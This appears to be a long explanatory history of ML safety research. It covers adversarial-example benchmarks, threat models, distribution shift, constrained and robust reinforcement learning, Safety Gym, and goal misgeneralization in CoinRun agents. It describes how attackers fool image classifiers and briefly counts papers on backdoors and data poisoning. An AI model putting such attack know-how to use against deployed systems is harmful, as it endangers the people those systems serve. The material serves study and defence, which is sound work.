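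In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues turned this test into a public leaderboard, which they presented in a contributed talk at the ICLR security workshop in 2021. They ran AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on researchers' own figures. They excluded models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. In their view, such features often obstruct the attack without making the model much more robust.

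The standard test, AutoAttack, could still overestimate a model's robustness. It cut one model's reported robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.5%, but when Croce and colleagues repeated its gradient-free attack from 30 starting points, the figure fell to 7.4%. They then added an automatic warning for when that attack finds noticeably more errors than the gradient-based ones.

They also checked how adversarial training affects a network's confidence. Most of the networks trained for the ℓ∞ limit were underconfident on ordinary images. Their expected calibration error averaged 21%, compared with 4% for a standard network, although temperature scaling removed much of the difference. These networks were also generally worse at detecting OOD inputs. Networks trained for the ℓ2 limit were less affected by both problems. Making a network more robust could therefore worsen its uncertainty estimates,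 and UDL covered both subjects.

### Goodfellow's case against the standard rules

SafeML's 35 papers included 14 on adversarial examples, but Ian Goodfellow, the workshop's main speaker on the subject, thought the field was studying too narrow a problem. Krakovna reported that he asked researchers in his talk to look beyond small changes within a norm ball and to build dynamic defences. The first request concerns the threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and can change.

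Goodfellow had already worked on this with Justin Gilmer, later an organiser of the first UDL workshop, and three other colleagues. In their 2018 paper they surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to obey such rules and could not find one.

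Papers often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag is much easier. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs blow down in the wind. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to avoid detection, because viewers will tolerate the lower quality. Spammers create their images from scratch.

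Norm balls are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it counts as a large change in every norm. Gilmer and colleagues tried two easily visible changes on the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken under the standard rules. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. When they drew random lines across the image, they typically needed six tries to cause an error.

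An attacker may not need to alter anything. In Goodfellow (2019), *A Research Agenda*, published two months before SafeML, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model makes a mistake, then submits that image again and again. If the model's ordinary error rate is *r* and the attacker can submit *m* images, the error rate under attack is about

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

If a model misclassifies 2% of ordinary images, the attacker needs 50 tries on average to find a mistake. The attacker can then resubmit that image, so the other 9,950 of 10,000 submissions are errors, or 99.5%. Adversarial training doesn't help, and often makes the result slightly worse because it raises the error rate on ordinary images. To keep the error rate under attack to 5%, the model would have to make only about one mistake in 10,000 on ordinary images.

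Goodfellow proposed a model that keeps changing after release, so that an attacker who exploits a mistake once may not be able to exploit it again. He acknowledged that this has a serious drawback. Engineers freeze models before release because further training can ruin them, and nobody can yet verify in advance that a model's future updates will all be reliable. SafeML's call also asked for verification, which is much harder when the model keeps changing.

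How much failed attempts matter to an attacker depends on the threat model. Someone trying to fool a face recognition system at a guarded entrance risks arrest with every failure, while someone testing fake images against a detector from anonymous accounts risks very little and needs only one image to get through.

RobustBench later made dynamic defences, one of the approaches Goodfellow had asked for, harder to compare with others. Its rules excluded random models and those that run an optimisation while classifying, which helped make the scores more trustworthy but ruled out some defences that adapt during use. Croce and colleagues named these defences as a possible future addition and promised to relax the rules once someone found a reliable way to test such defences. "Fighting Gradients with Gradients: Dynamic Defenses against Adversarial Attacks" appeared at the same ICLR workshop as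 the leaderboard.

### In defence of norm balls

Norm balls are very practical because the correct answer stays known. A photograph labelled as a cat still shows a cat after every colour value has changed by up to 8, so a computer can score any number of altered images. Without such a limit, a person might have to look at each image and decide what it now shows. Goodfellow and two colleagues had originally proposed the norm ball as a toy problem for this reason, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems.

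By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought this hope had failed, because the best solutions trained directly for the measure and did not protect against other kinds of change. Goodfellow added a note to their joint paper that studying small changes could still be useful as basic research. He also disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack, which he thought should depend on how often attackers are present. In one comparison in the paper, a defended model was worth using only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of its inputs.

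Croce and colleagues called robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient". An attacker who may make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails against small changes will also fail against that attacker. They also noted that adversarial training had proved useful for other purposes, such as interpretability, which was the subject of a SafeML talk. These are good reasons to study norm balls, but they don't justify presenting the results as protection for self-driving cars, and Croce and colleagues warned that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

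Security researchers had not settled the question either. The organisers of ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* workshop (2019), held on the same day as the first UDL workshop, still hoped to reach a consensus on a rigorous definition of adversarial attacks.

### Robustness to changes that nobody chose

Natural shifts had already caused trouble in practice. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) mentions classifiers for diabetic eye disease that had worked well in the laboratory but did worse when health workers in Thailand used them in the field. Researchers had mostly studied artificial changes, such as added noise or simulated fog, because these are easy to produce. Two posters at UDL in 2020 reported different findings on whether methods that help with artificial changes also help with natural ones.

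*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, under 213 conditions. These included natural shifts such as new test photographs collected in the same way as the original test set, objects in unusual settings, and neighbouring frames of a video.

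They argued that accuracy on the new images is a misleading measure of robustness, because a better model usually does better everywhere. Their first measure, effective robustness, removes this effect:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. The second measure, relative robustness, is how much a robustness method changes a model's shifted accuracy.

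Suppose a model gets 88% on the standard test and 77% on the shifted one. After special training it gets 80% and 71%, while ordinary models with 80% on the standard test usually get 68% on the shifted one. Its effective robustness is 71 − 68, or 3 points, but its relative robustness is 71 − 77, or −6. The gap between the two tests has narrowed, but the model scores lower on both. Taori and colleagues found this pattern with adversarially trained networks on video frames. On one video dataset, the networks' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but their relative robustness was −8.5.

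A model's accuracy on the standard ImageNet test predicted its accuracy on the new photographs almost perfectly. Most methods meant to improve robustness gave no extra robustness to natural shifts, and robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small and inconsistent. One model trained on Google's 300 million images had an effective robustness (accuracy beyond what the standard test predicted) of 1.1 percentage points, while another had −0.2.

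Hendrycks and colleagues, whose co-authors included Gilmer and Jacob Steinhardt, were more optimistic about special methods. They built four new test sets:

- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, pieces of embroidery and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- StreetView StoreFronts has pictures of shops. The training images came from North America in 2019 and one type of camera, and each test set changed the year, the country or the camera.
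- DeepFashion Remixed varies the size, angle, zoom and visibility of clothes.
- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs that were blurry to begin with.

The table gives error rates for some of the models on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-R. All but the last use ResNet-50.

| Model | Error on photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
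| About ten times as much labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| Two methods of distorting training images (AugMix and DeepAugment) | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

Adversarial training had the smallest gap but the highest error on both sets, the problem that relative robustness is meant to expose. Training on heavily distorted images lowered the error on ImageNet-R by more than 10 points and barely raised it on photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as clear evidence that methods developed for artificial changes can help with natural ones. They also found that results on artificial blur were a good guide to results on real blur.

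Error rates on the shop pictures roughly doubled when the pictures came from France, and none of the methods the researchers tried helped much. They suggested that distorting the training images makes a network rely less on texture, which helps it recognize a dog in a painting but doesn't help with unfamiliar architecture.

The two groups disagreed less than their abstracts suggest. Taori and colleagues tested photographs and found almost no benefit from special methods, while Hendrycks and colleagues found a large benefit on renditions and little on foreign shops. Both concluded that no method they tested worked consistently. The extra data in the table barely helped, but Hendrycks and colleagues noted that training on a billion Instagram pictures could help with ImageNet-R. Instagram already contains renditions, so some of the benefit of varied data may come from training on images similar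 to those in the test.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a poster at UDL that year, extended the first result to other tasks, including classifying satellite and wildlife camera images and estimating an object's position. Accuracy on familiar data again strongly predicted accuracy on shifted data, across architectures, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The relationship was weaker for some artificial changes to CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images.

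For most of these shifts, the simplest way to get a more robust model was therefore to get a more accurate one. A special method should be credited with improving robustness only if it beats that trend. But the medical exception matters, because hospitals were among UDL's standard examples of where robustness was needed. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models which do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data. An engineer can't safely assume the trend holds without testing on data from where the model will be used.

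### Safety as a constraint

Chen and colleagues, who organised the 2021 ICLR security workshop, took safety to mean satisfying constraints, such as not hitting pedestrians. This is stricter than requiring high robust accuracy. A classifier that withstood attacks on 75% of images would have led the leaderboard in 2021, but a car that avoided only 75% of pedestrians would be unsafe. Constraints also apply to the whole system rather than to the classifier alone. A car can misread a sign without hitting anyone, or hit someone even though its classifier made no mistake.

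Few of the papers were about constraints. Sorted by title, the 50 accepted papers fall into these groups:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples and defences against them | 25 |
| Poisoned training data and backdoors | 10 |
| Privacy and federated learning | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 |
| Other, including verification and anomaly detection | 6 |

Some papers fit more than one group, such as one about poisoning reinforcement learning agents, which counts here as poisoning. However they are grouped, at least 35 of the 50 are about attacks. The call invited two communities, but most of the papers came from one of them. The clearest examples of safety in the organisers' sense are two reinforcement learning papers, one on exploring safely despite disturbances and one on safe learning with a model of the environment. "Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents" was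 also in the safety group. The speakers included Aleksander Mądry and several security researchers.

### Adversarial robustness in 2026

Progress on the standard test has been steady but slow. The 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.0% on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack. The best model on RobustBench in spring 2021 reached 66.6%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the current best as 75.3%, which means that the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of these small photographs when an attacker can make tiny changes to them.

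Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary ones to find out the downsides of the extra robustness. The best defended model classifies 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the best ordinary model 99.5%, so the defended one makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. Goodfellow's attacker, who waits for a mistake and repeats it, would need about 16 tries on average against the defended model and 200 against the ordinary one.

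Part of that difference comes from comparing different kinds of network. On ImageNet, Bunzel could match all 30 defended models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design, and the defended models were 8.5 points less accurate on average. Only one was more accurate than its counterpart, by 0.4 points. The real gap may be larger, because Bunzel took some of the ordinary networks' scores from an older training recipe when a better one was available.

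The 98 defended models in the main CIFAR-10 category date from 2018 to 2024, which suggests that researchers have lost some interest in the test. It also covers only image classifiers. A norm ball is hard to apply to a chatbot because the user writes the whole message, so there is no original that the attack must stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that attackers who can write their own input were the more realistic threat.

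## What did safe decision-making and safe reinforcement learning mean?

An agent's mistakes change the situations it faces next, unlike an image classifier's. A car that brakes late, for example, is soon too close to the car in front. Researchers on safe decision-making therefore judged whole sequences of actions. In the 2019 NeurIPS call for *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making*, the organisers wrote that a safe policy could mean one that performs at least as well as some baseline or one that avoids certain undesirable situations. They asked how an agent could learn either kind of policy when its model of the world is uncertain.

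Researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward for each step. Its transition probabilities give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to another. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what is likely to come next. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

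$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here *r*_t is the reward at step *t*, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value.

A constrained MDP adds one or more costs, which the agent must keep within limits that a person has chosen:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i$$

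*J*_c is the expected total of a cost, and *d* is the limit on that total. A self-driving car might earn reward for quick trips and incur a cost for each collision.

### What a limit on average cost allows

Suppose an agent has two policies. Policy A is fast, with a return (total reward) of 10 and a cost of 3 in every episode. Policy B has a return of 6 and a cost of 0.5. The limit on expected cost is 1, so the agent can't always use A, but it can choose A at random with probability 0.2 before each episode and otherwise use B. The expected cost is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, which just meets the limit, and the expected return is 6.8. Using A more often would break the limit, so this mixture is the best solution. However, one episode in five still has a cost of 3, and the lower cost of the other four doesn't help the people harmed in it.

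An engineer could instead subtract a penalty of λ per unit of cost from the reward. A then scores 10 − 3λ and B scores 6 − 0.5λ, so the agent always chooses A if λ is below 1.6 and B if it is above. At 1.6, A, B and every mixture of the two score the same, so no fixed penalty makes the agent choose the 20% mixture in particular.

Lagrangian methods adjust the fine during training, raising it when costs are over the limit and lowering it when they are under. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) argues for this approach with the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips earn enough, reckless driving may be profitable. It is easier to choose an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm set the fine.

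### Averaging over the worst episodes

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) replaced the limit on average cost with limits on rare, large losses. One of these, a chance constraint, limits the probability of a high total cost. If at most 5% of episodes could cost more than 1, the agent could not use the 20% mixture. This works well when there is a clear failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. But it ignores how bad the failures are, so a policy whose worst 5% of episodes cost 3,000 each would pass as easily as one whose worst 5% cost 3 each.

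Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_w \left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Z-w)^+\right] \right\}$$

*Z* is the total cost of an episode, and (*Z* − *w*)⁺ is the amount by which it exceeds *w*, or zero if it doesn't. The best *w* is the lowest cost within the worst fraction of episodes. In the worst quarter of the mixture's episodes, four-fifths cost 3 and the rest cost 0.5, so CVaR is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5.

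If the limit of 1 applied to this figure, the agent could use A in only 5% of episodes, and its return would fall to 6.2. Each of those episodes would still have a cost of 3. To rule out A altogether, an engineer would have to limit the cost of every episode, which would reduce the return to 6.

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on an advertising problem, where the constraint kept a company's worst-case revenue above its yearly target. The same mathematics applies when the constraint limits injuries to pedestrians.

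The 2019 organisers also wanted a better understanding of how risk relates to robustness. Two of them, Yinlam Chow and Shie Mannor, had co-written *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015), which proved that CVaR equals the expected cost when an adversary may alter the transition probabilities within a budget.

Suppose that bad luck, rather than a coin toss, makes one episode in five cost 3, while the others cost 0.5. With a budget of 4, the adversary can make any course of events up to four times as likely. It therefore raises the chance of a costly episode from 20% to 80%, which brings the expected cost to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5. This equals the average cost over the worst quarter of episodes. An agent that prepares for bad luck in this way is also protected against some errors in its model.

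The budget covers the whole episode. The adversary can double the chance of a bad outcome at two steps or quadruple it at one, but it can't quadruple it at every step. A standard robust MDP allows the worst case at every step, which leads to much more cautious policies.

### When the model is wrong

Engineers usually have to estimate transition probabilities from limited data. A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with a set 𝒫 of plausible ones, called the uncertainty set. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

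$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi, P)$$

The guarantee depends on the true probabilities being in the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that if the method of building the set captures the true probabilities 95% of the time, the policy will do at least as well as its calculated worst case at least 95% of the time. If an engineer builds the set from summer driving, it may not include the effects of ice. A wider set is more likely to include them, but it makes the agent more cautious. The 2019 organisers complained in their call that existing robust methods gave up too much performance.

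Robust problems can be hard to solve. Grand-Clément gives an example that resembles Kosoy's two buttons, except that neither is fatal. One action always leads to a reward and the other to nothing, but the agent isn't told which is which. If it chooses by coin toss every time, it can expect 50 rewards in 100 rounds. If it tosses a coin only in the first round and then uses what it has learned, it can expect 99.5. So the best policy may need to remember earlier rounds, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. With an unrestricted uncertainty set, even calculating the worst case for a given policy can be NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known.

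To keep the calculation manageable, researchers tend to assume rectangularity, which means that the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state separately. For example, an east wind might endanger the first half of a drone flight and a west wind the second. A rectangular model allows the wind to blow from the east and then from the west, even if the engineer knows it will keep one direction all day, so the drone's plan guards against weather that won't occur.

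The theory is still developing. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveyed it for researchers in AI and formal verification. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still assumes rectangularity throughout. Grand-Clément used ChatGPT to find two of the hardness proofs in the 2026 notes.

Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same idea to decisions based on a sample. Suppose a machine failed on 10 of 100 recorded days, each failure costs 100, and a backup costs 15 a day. At the recorded failure rate, failures cost an average of 10 a day, so the backup isn't worth buying. But if the engineer wants protection against any failure rate up to 20%, the worst case is an average cost of 20 a day, and the backup is worth buying.

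Daniel Kuhn of EPFL, a Swiss university, argued for this approach at the 2019 workshop. According to the abstract on the NeurIPS workshop's site, he wanted to limit "disappointment", the probability that a decision's true expected cost is higher than predicted. Preparing for every distribution within a certain distance of the data is the least cautious method that keeps this probability low enough. The result assumes independent samples from the distribution the decision will face, so it would not cover a machine that has begun to wear out since the records ended.

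### Testing a policy on old records

A hospital can't safely try out a treatment policy just to see whether it is dangerous. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records of decisions made under an old one. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would do:

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right] G_i$$

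*G*_i is the return in record *i*, and the fraction compares how likely each policy was to take the recorded action *a*_t in state *s*_t.

Suppose doctors gave drug X to half their patients, and the new policy would give it to 90%. Each patient who got X has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If X always works and the alternative never does, the new policy's true success rate is 90%. But if six of ten recorded patients happened to get X, the estimate is 6 × 1.8/10, or 108%.

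*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that replacing the old policy's true probabilities with estimates from the same data often helps. Here that means using 60% instead of 50%, so each weight becomes 1.5 and the estimate is exactly 90%.

The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions. After ten decisions, a patient who got X every time would have a weight of about 357, so a few unusual patients could determine the result. A speaker from Cornell said at the 2019 workshop that this "curse of horizon" makes some long-running problems fundamentally intractable.

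Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy needs more than a good estimate of its value. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes high-confidence off-policy evaluation, the task of finding a lower bound on the policy's value that holds with, say, 95% confidence. Thomas and colleagues had derived such bounds in 2015. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that one can use them to search for a policy that is very unlikely to fall below a required level of performance. This is close to the first meaning of safety in the workshop's call.

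*Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports that a tight bound of this kind could require ten million recorded episodes, and few hospitals have that many comparable patients.

Off-policy evaluation also assumes that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one would take, and that the records include whatever influenced both the decision and the result. If doctors gave X mainly to patients who looked healthier, and didn't record how healthy they looked, X will appear to work better than it does.

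Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard told the workshop that such assumptions put fundamental limits on statistical methods, and suggested two ways for experts to help. The computer could find several different policies that can't be told apart using the data and let experts choose between them. They could also check the data points that most affect an estimate.

### Overriding the agent

A safety filter lets a learned policy act freely until it is about to do something dangerous, then takes over. Marco Pavone of Stanford described a filter for self-driving cars at the workshop. It uses backward reachability analysis, which works backwards from collisions to find every situation in which another driver could force one, whatever the self-driving car did. The filter must keep the car out of those situations. Pavone had tested the system on a full-sized vehicle.

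Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 40 metres to stop. The filter can leave the learned policy in control at 60 metres, but must start braking by 40 metres. If ice halves the braking power, the car needs 80 metres, and a filter that waits until 40 metres will brake too late. The guarantee therefore depends on a correct model of the car and correct limits on road conditions and other drivers' behaviour.

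The blocker that Kenton and colleagues presented at SafeML served a similar purpose, but it learned from examples which actions were dangerous and offered no guarantee. Control engineers hoped to combine learning with guarantees. In the call for EasyChair's *Safe Control and Learning under Uncertainty Workshop* (2021), the organisers proposed using established control methods as "safety monitors or safety shields" around a learned controller.

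### The fields behind the 2019 workshop

Most of these methods were much older than the workshop. Operations researchers were using MDPs to manage inventories in the 1950s, and Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs back to 1973. Reachability analysis came from control engineering and importance sampling from statistics. Several people at the workshop had also worked on these methods for years. Chow, Mannor, Pavone and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh had each co-written at least one of the two 2015 papers on CVaR, and Scott Niekum, an invited speaker, had co-written the paper on estimated probabilities.

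The other talks were similarly practical:

- Dimitar Filev of Ford spoke about using rules and models to make learned driving policies safer, and about finding rules that explain what such a policy does.
- Thorsten Joachims of Cornell presumably gave the talk on search engines and recommender systems, which can rank people or products unfairly even when their training data is unbiased.
- Niekum, from the University of Texas at Austin, wanted to bring high-confidence methods to robots, which usually lack the good models and plentiful data that those methods need.

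Niekum's talk came closest to value alignment. It included safe imitation learning, in which a robot learns from a person without knowing what reward that person is pursuing. None of the six research questions in the call was about where the reward or the list of undesirable situations should come from. The organisers did ask how to measure robustness, which they called "an overused term with too many different meanings".

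### Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for constrained RL, three weeks before the 2019 workshop. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed making constrained RL the standard way to study safe exploration. They argued that researchers should specify safety separately from task performance, and therefore rejected approaches that only keep an agent's reward above a minimum. Keeping reward above a minimum was one of the two kinds of safety in the workshop's call.

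A robot in Safety Gym has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target while avoiding forbidden areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving "gremlins". The robot is a simple point that turns and moves, a small wheeled car or a four-legged "Doggo". The three robots, three tasks and two difficulty levels make 18 environments, and nine more have no constraints. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe route.

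Each episode had 1,000 steps, and its cost was the number of steps with any unsafe contact. The expected cost had to be at most 25. Ray and colleagues trained the point and the car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs in each environment. They compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with versions that added an adjustable penalty for unsafe contact. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at each update. The table gives averages over all 18 environments as percentages of PPO's results.

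| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| PPO with adjustable fine | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO with adjustable fine | 33% | 2% | 27% |

The adjustable penalties nearly enforced the limit, but the agents achieved only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. CPO did badly, which contradicted an earlier paper that Achiam co-wrote. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned that better settings might improve the results.

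TRPO with a penalty achieved 57% of ordinary PPO's return with the point robot but only 5% with Doggo, and PPO with a penalty achieved none with Doggo. Ordinary PPO had taught Doggo to walk, and a robot that hardly moves can easily stay within a limit on collisions, so the difficulty was in learning to walk safely.

Like any limit on average cost, the benchmark's limit also allowed severe failures if they were rare enough. An agent could avoid all unsafe contact in 39 episodes, spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in contact with something dangerous, and still average a cost of 25 per episode. The benchmark also assigned the same cost to every kind of unsafe contact, whether the agent hit a moving gremlin or touched a vase.

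The agents also had accidents while learning. A run of 10 million steps could include 250,000 unsafe ones even if it met the limit on average throughout. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that standard methods of this type have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They thought that agents with a memory or a model of the world might need fewer. Such events may be acceptable in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues argued for safe exploration because agents would increasingly have to train in the real world.

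A later suite, safe-control-gym, tested methods from control engineering alongside RL, as *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* describes.

### Who supplies the cost function?

Every method in this section requires someone to specify which outcomes are bad. Constrained MDPs and CVaR need a cost function, a safety filter needs a definition of a collision, and off-policy evaluation needs records of the outcomes that matter. The easier version of Safety Gym's goal task includes a vase but doesn't penalize the robot for hitting it, so a robot could run into the vase in every episode and still have a perfect safety score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned of this problem, also using a vase as an example.

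Ray and colleagues discussed the objection that constraints only move the alignment problem from the reward to the cost. They replied that researchers could learn cost functions from human data, as they were doing with reward functions. They also suggested that prohibitions would carry over between tasks better than rewards. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both.

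This is plausible for hitting people, which is easy to describe and almost always wrong, but less convincing for harms that depend on the situation. For example, Ray and colleagues wanted recommender systems to avoid showing psychologically harmful content, but the same article might help one reader and harm another. They presented the benefits of separate constraints as conjectures, and their experiments used only hand-written costs.

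*Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems*, held at NeurIPS two years after the first workshop, gave the question more attention. Its organisers, Balakrishna and colleagues, included AI safety in their call as one of the fields they wanted to connect. One of their seven topics was "Specifying Undesirable Behaviors", or how to tell an agent what to avoid so that it can learn new tasks safely. Their examples of harm included misinformation on social media, dangerous products in online shops and robots that collide with people. The other topics, including exploration, off-policy evaluation and provably safe controllers, were closer to those of 2019.

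Two alignment researchers had prominent places in the programme. Rohin Shah, then on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team (Future of Life Institute, *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, 2021), gave an invited talk, listed without a title (Shah, 2021). In NeurIPS's *Safe RL Debate* (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Aleksandra Faust debated against Animesh Garg and Emma Brunskill, but the programme doesn't record the motion. Mannor's NeurIPS talk that year was called *A Retrospective of robust RL*.

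The site lists 28 papers. Judging by their titles, two were about learning constraints from people's behaviour and one was about avoiding side effects. Most of the others dealt with control, robustness, attacks or risk. The best paper award went to work on attacking RL agents. Alignment researchers featured more prominently in the talks and discussions than alignment did in the papers.

Learning constraints from behaviour assumes that people sometimes give up reward for a reason. If drivers regularly take a long way round when a shorter road isn't blocked, an agent might infer that the shorter road is off limits. But the drivers may just be avoiding its potholes. And if nobody in the data had a reason to drive across a playground, the agent has little evidence that it shouldn't.

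## What did this framing leave out, and did that matter?

An agent can pursue the wrong goal even when its designer has specified the reward correctly. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a poster at UDL in 2021, described agents that did this. It was the only one of more than 100 posters there whose title was about an agent with the wrong objective. A longer version appeared at ICML the next year, retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The paper is a good test case because it expresses a worry about advanced AI in the vocabulary of robustness.

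### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, the platform game that Kenton and colleagues had simplified for their SafeML paper. The agent starts at the left of a level, earns 10 points for reaching the coin and has to avoid monsters as well as lava. In the ordinary game, the coin is always at the far right. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agent still avoided both hazards, but it ran to the end of the level and generally got the coin only if it ran into the coin on the way.

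The reward was correct, since only the coin earned points. But on every training level, getting the coin and running to the right earned the same points, so the agent could not tell from the rewards which goal was intended, even with more levels of the same kind.

Even "reach the end of the level" may overstate what the agent had learned. The part of the network that estimates future reward responded strongly to the wall at the end, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 tests. Its policy was apparently just to keep going right, while its estimate of future reward had come to depend on the wall.

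In another game, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so gathering every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent made detours to collect keys it could never use.

Varying the training levels was an effective remedy. In CoinRun, the agent ignored the coin much less often when the researchers moved it at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level. The agent then went for the coin wherever it was in the test levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different remedy, in which the agent kept learning on levels with the coin moved but received no reward information there.

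Both remedies require someone to know what might change. That is easy with one coin in a video game, but the designer of a household robot would have to think of every feature of the training homes that happened to coincide with success.

### Losing an ability or keeping it

Langosco and colleagues distinguished two ways an agent can fail on unfamiliar inputs. In a capability failure, the agent can no longer do anything useful. The example in their ICML slides is a CoinRun agent that plays badly after the picture's contrast changes. In goal misgeneralization, the agent plays as well as before but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that falls into the lava and one that skilfully runs past the coin both score zero, so average reward doesn't distinguish the two failures.

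The researchers therefore proposed a separate test, based on the path τ that an agent takes. They calculate how probable the path would be for an agent that is heading for some goal, averaging over the possible goals and allowing for some random moves. They then calculate how probable it would be for a "device", which only reacts in fixed ways to what is in front of it. The path counts as goal-directed if

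$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

They illustrated this on a 20-by-20 grid. One simulated agent walks straight to the square where the goal used to be from any starting point. Another has learned a single route, and if it starts elsewhere, it wanders at random until it crosses that route. Both may miss the new goal, but only the first has kept its ability to navigate.

The difference matters because a capability failure often limits the damage. A delivery robot that can't drive in snow will probably get stuck. One that can, but has learned to take parcels to the wrong place, will deliver them all there, and better driving would only help it do so.

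### What the word "robustness" gained and lost

Langosco and colleagues were taking a concern from the alignment community to people who studied classifiers, and calling it robustness gave that audience at UDL a reason to look at it. They wrote that they hoped to introduce the problem to a broader audience. The project had started at the AI Safety Camp, which brought the researchers together and funded the work with MIRI.

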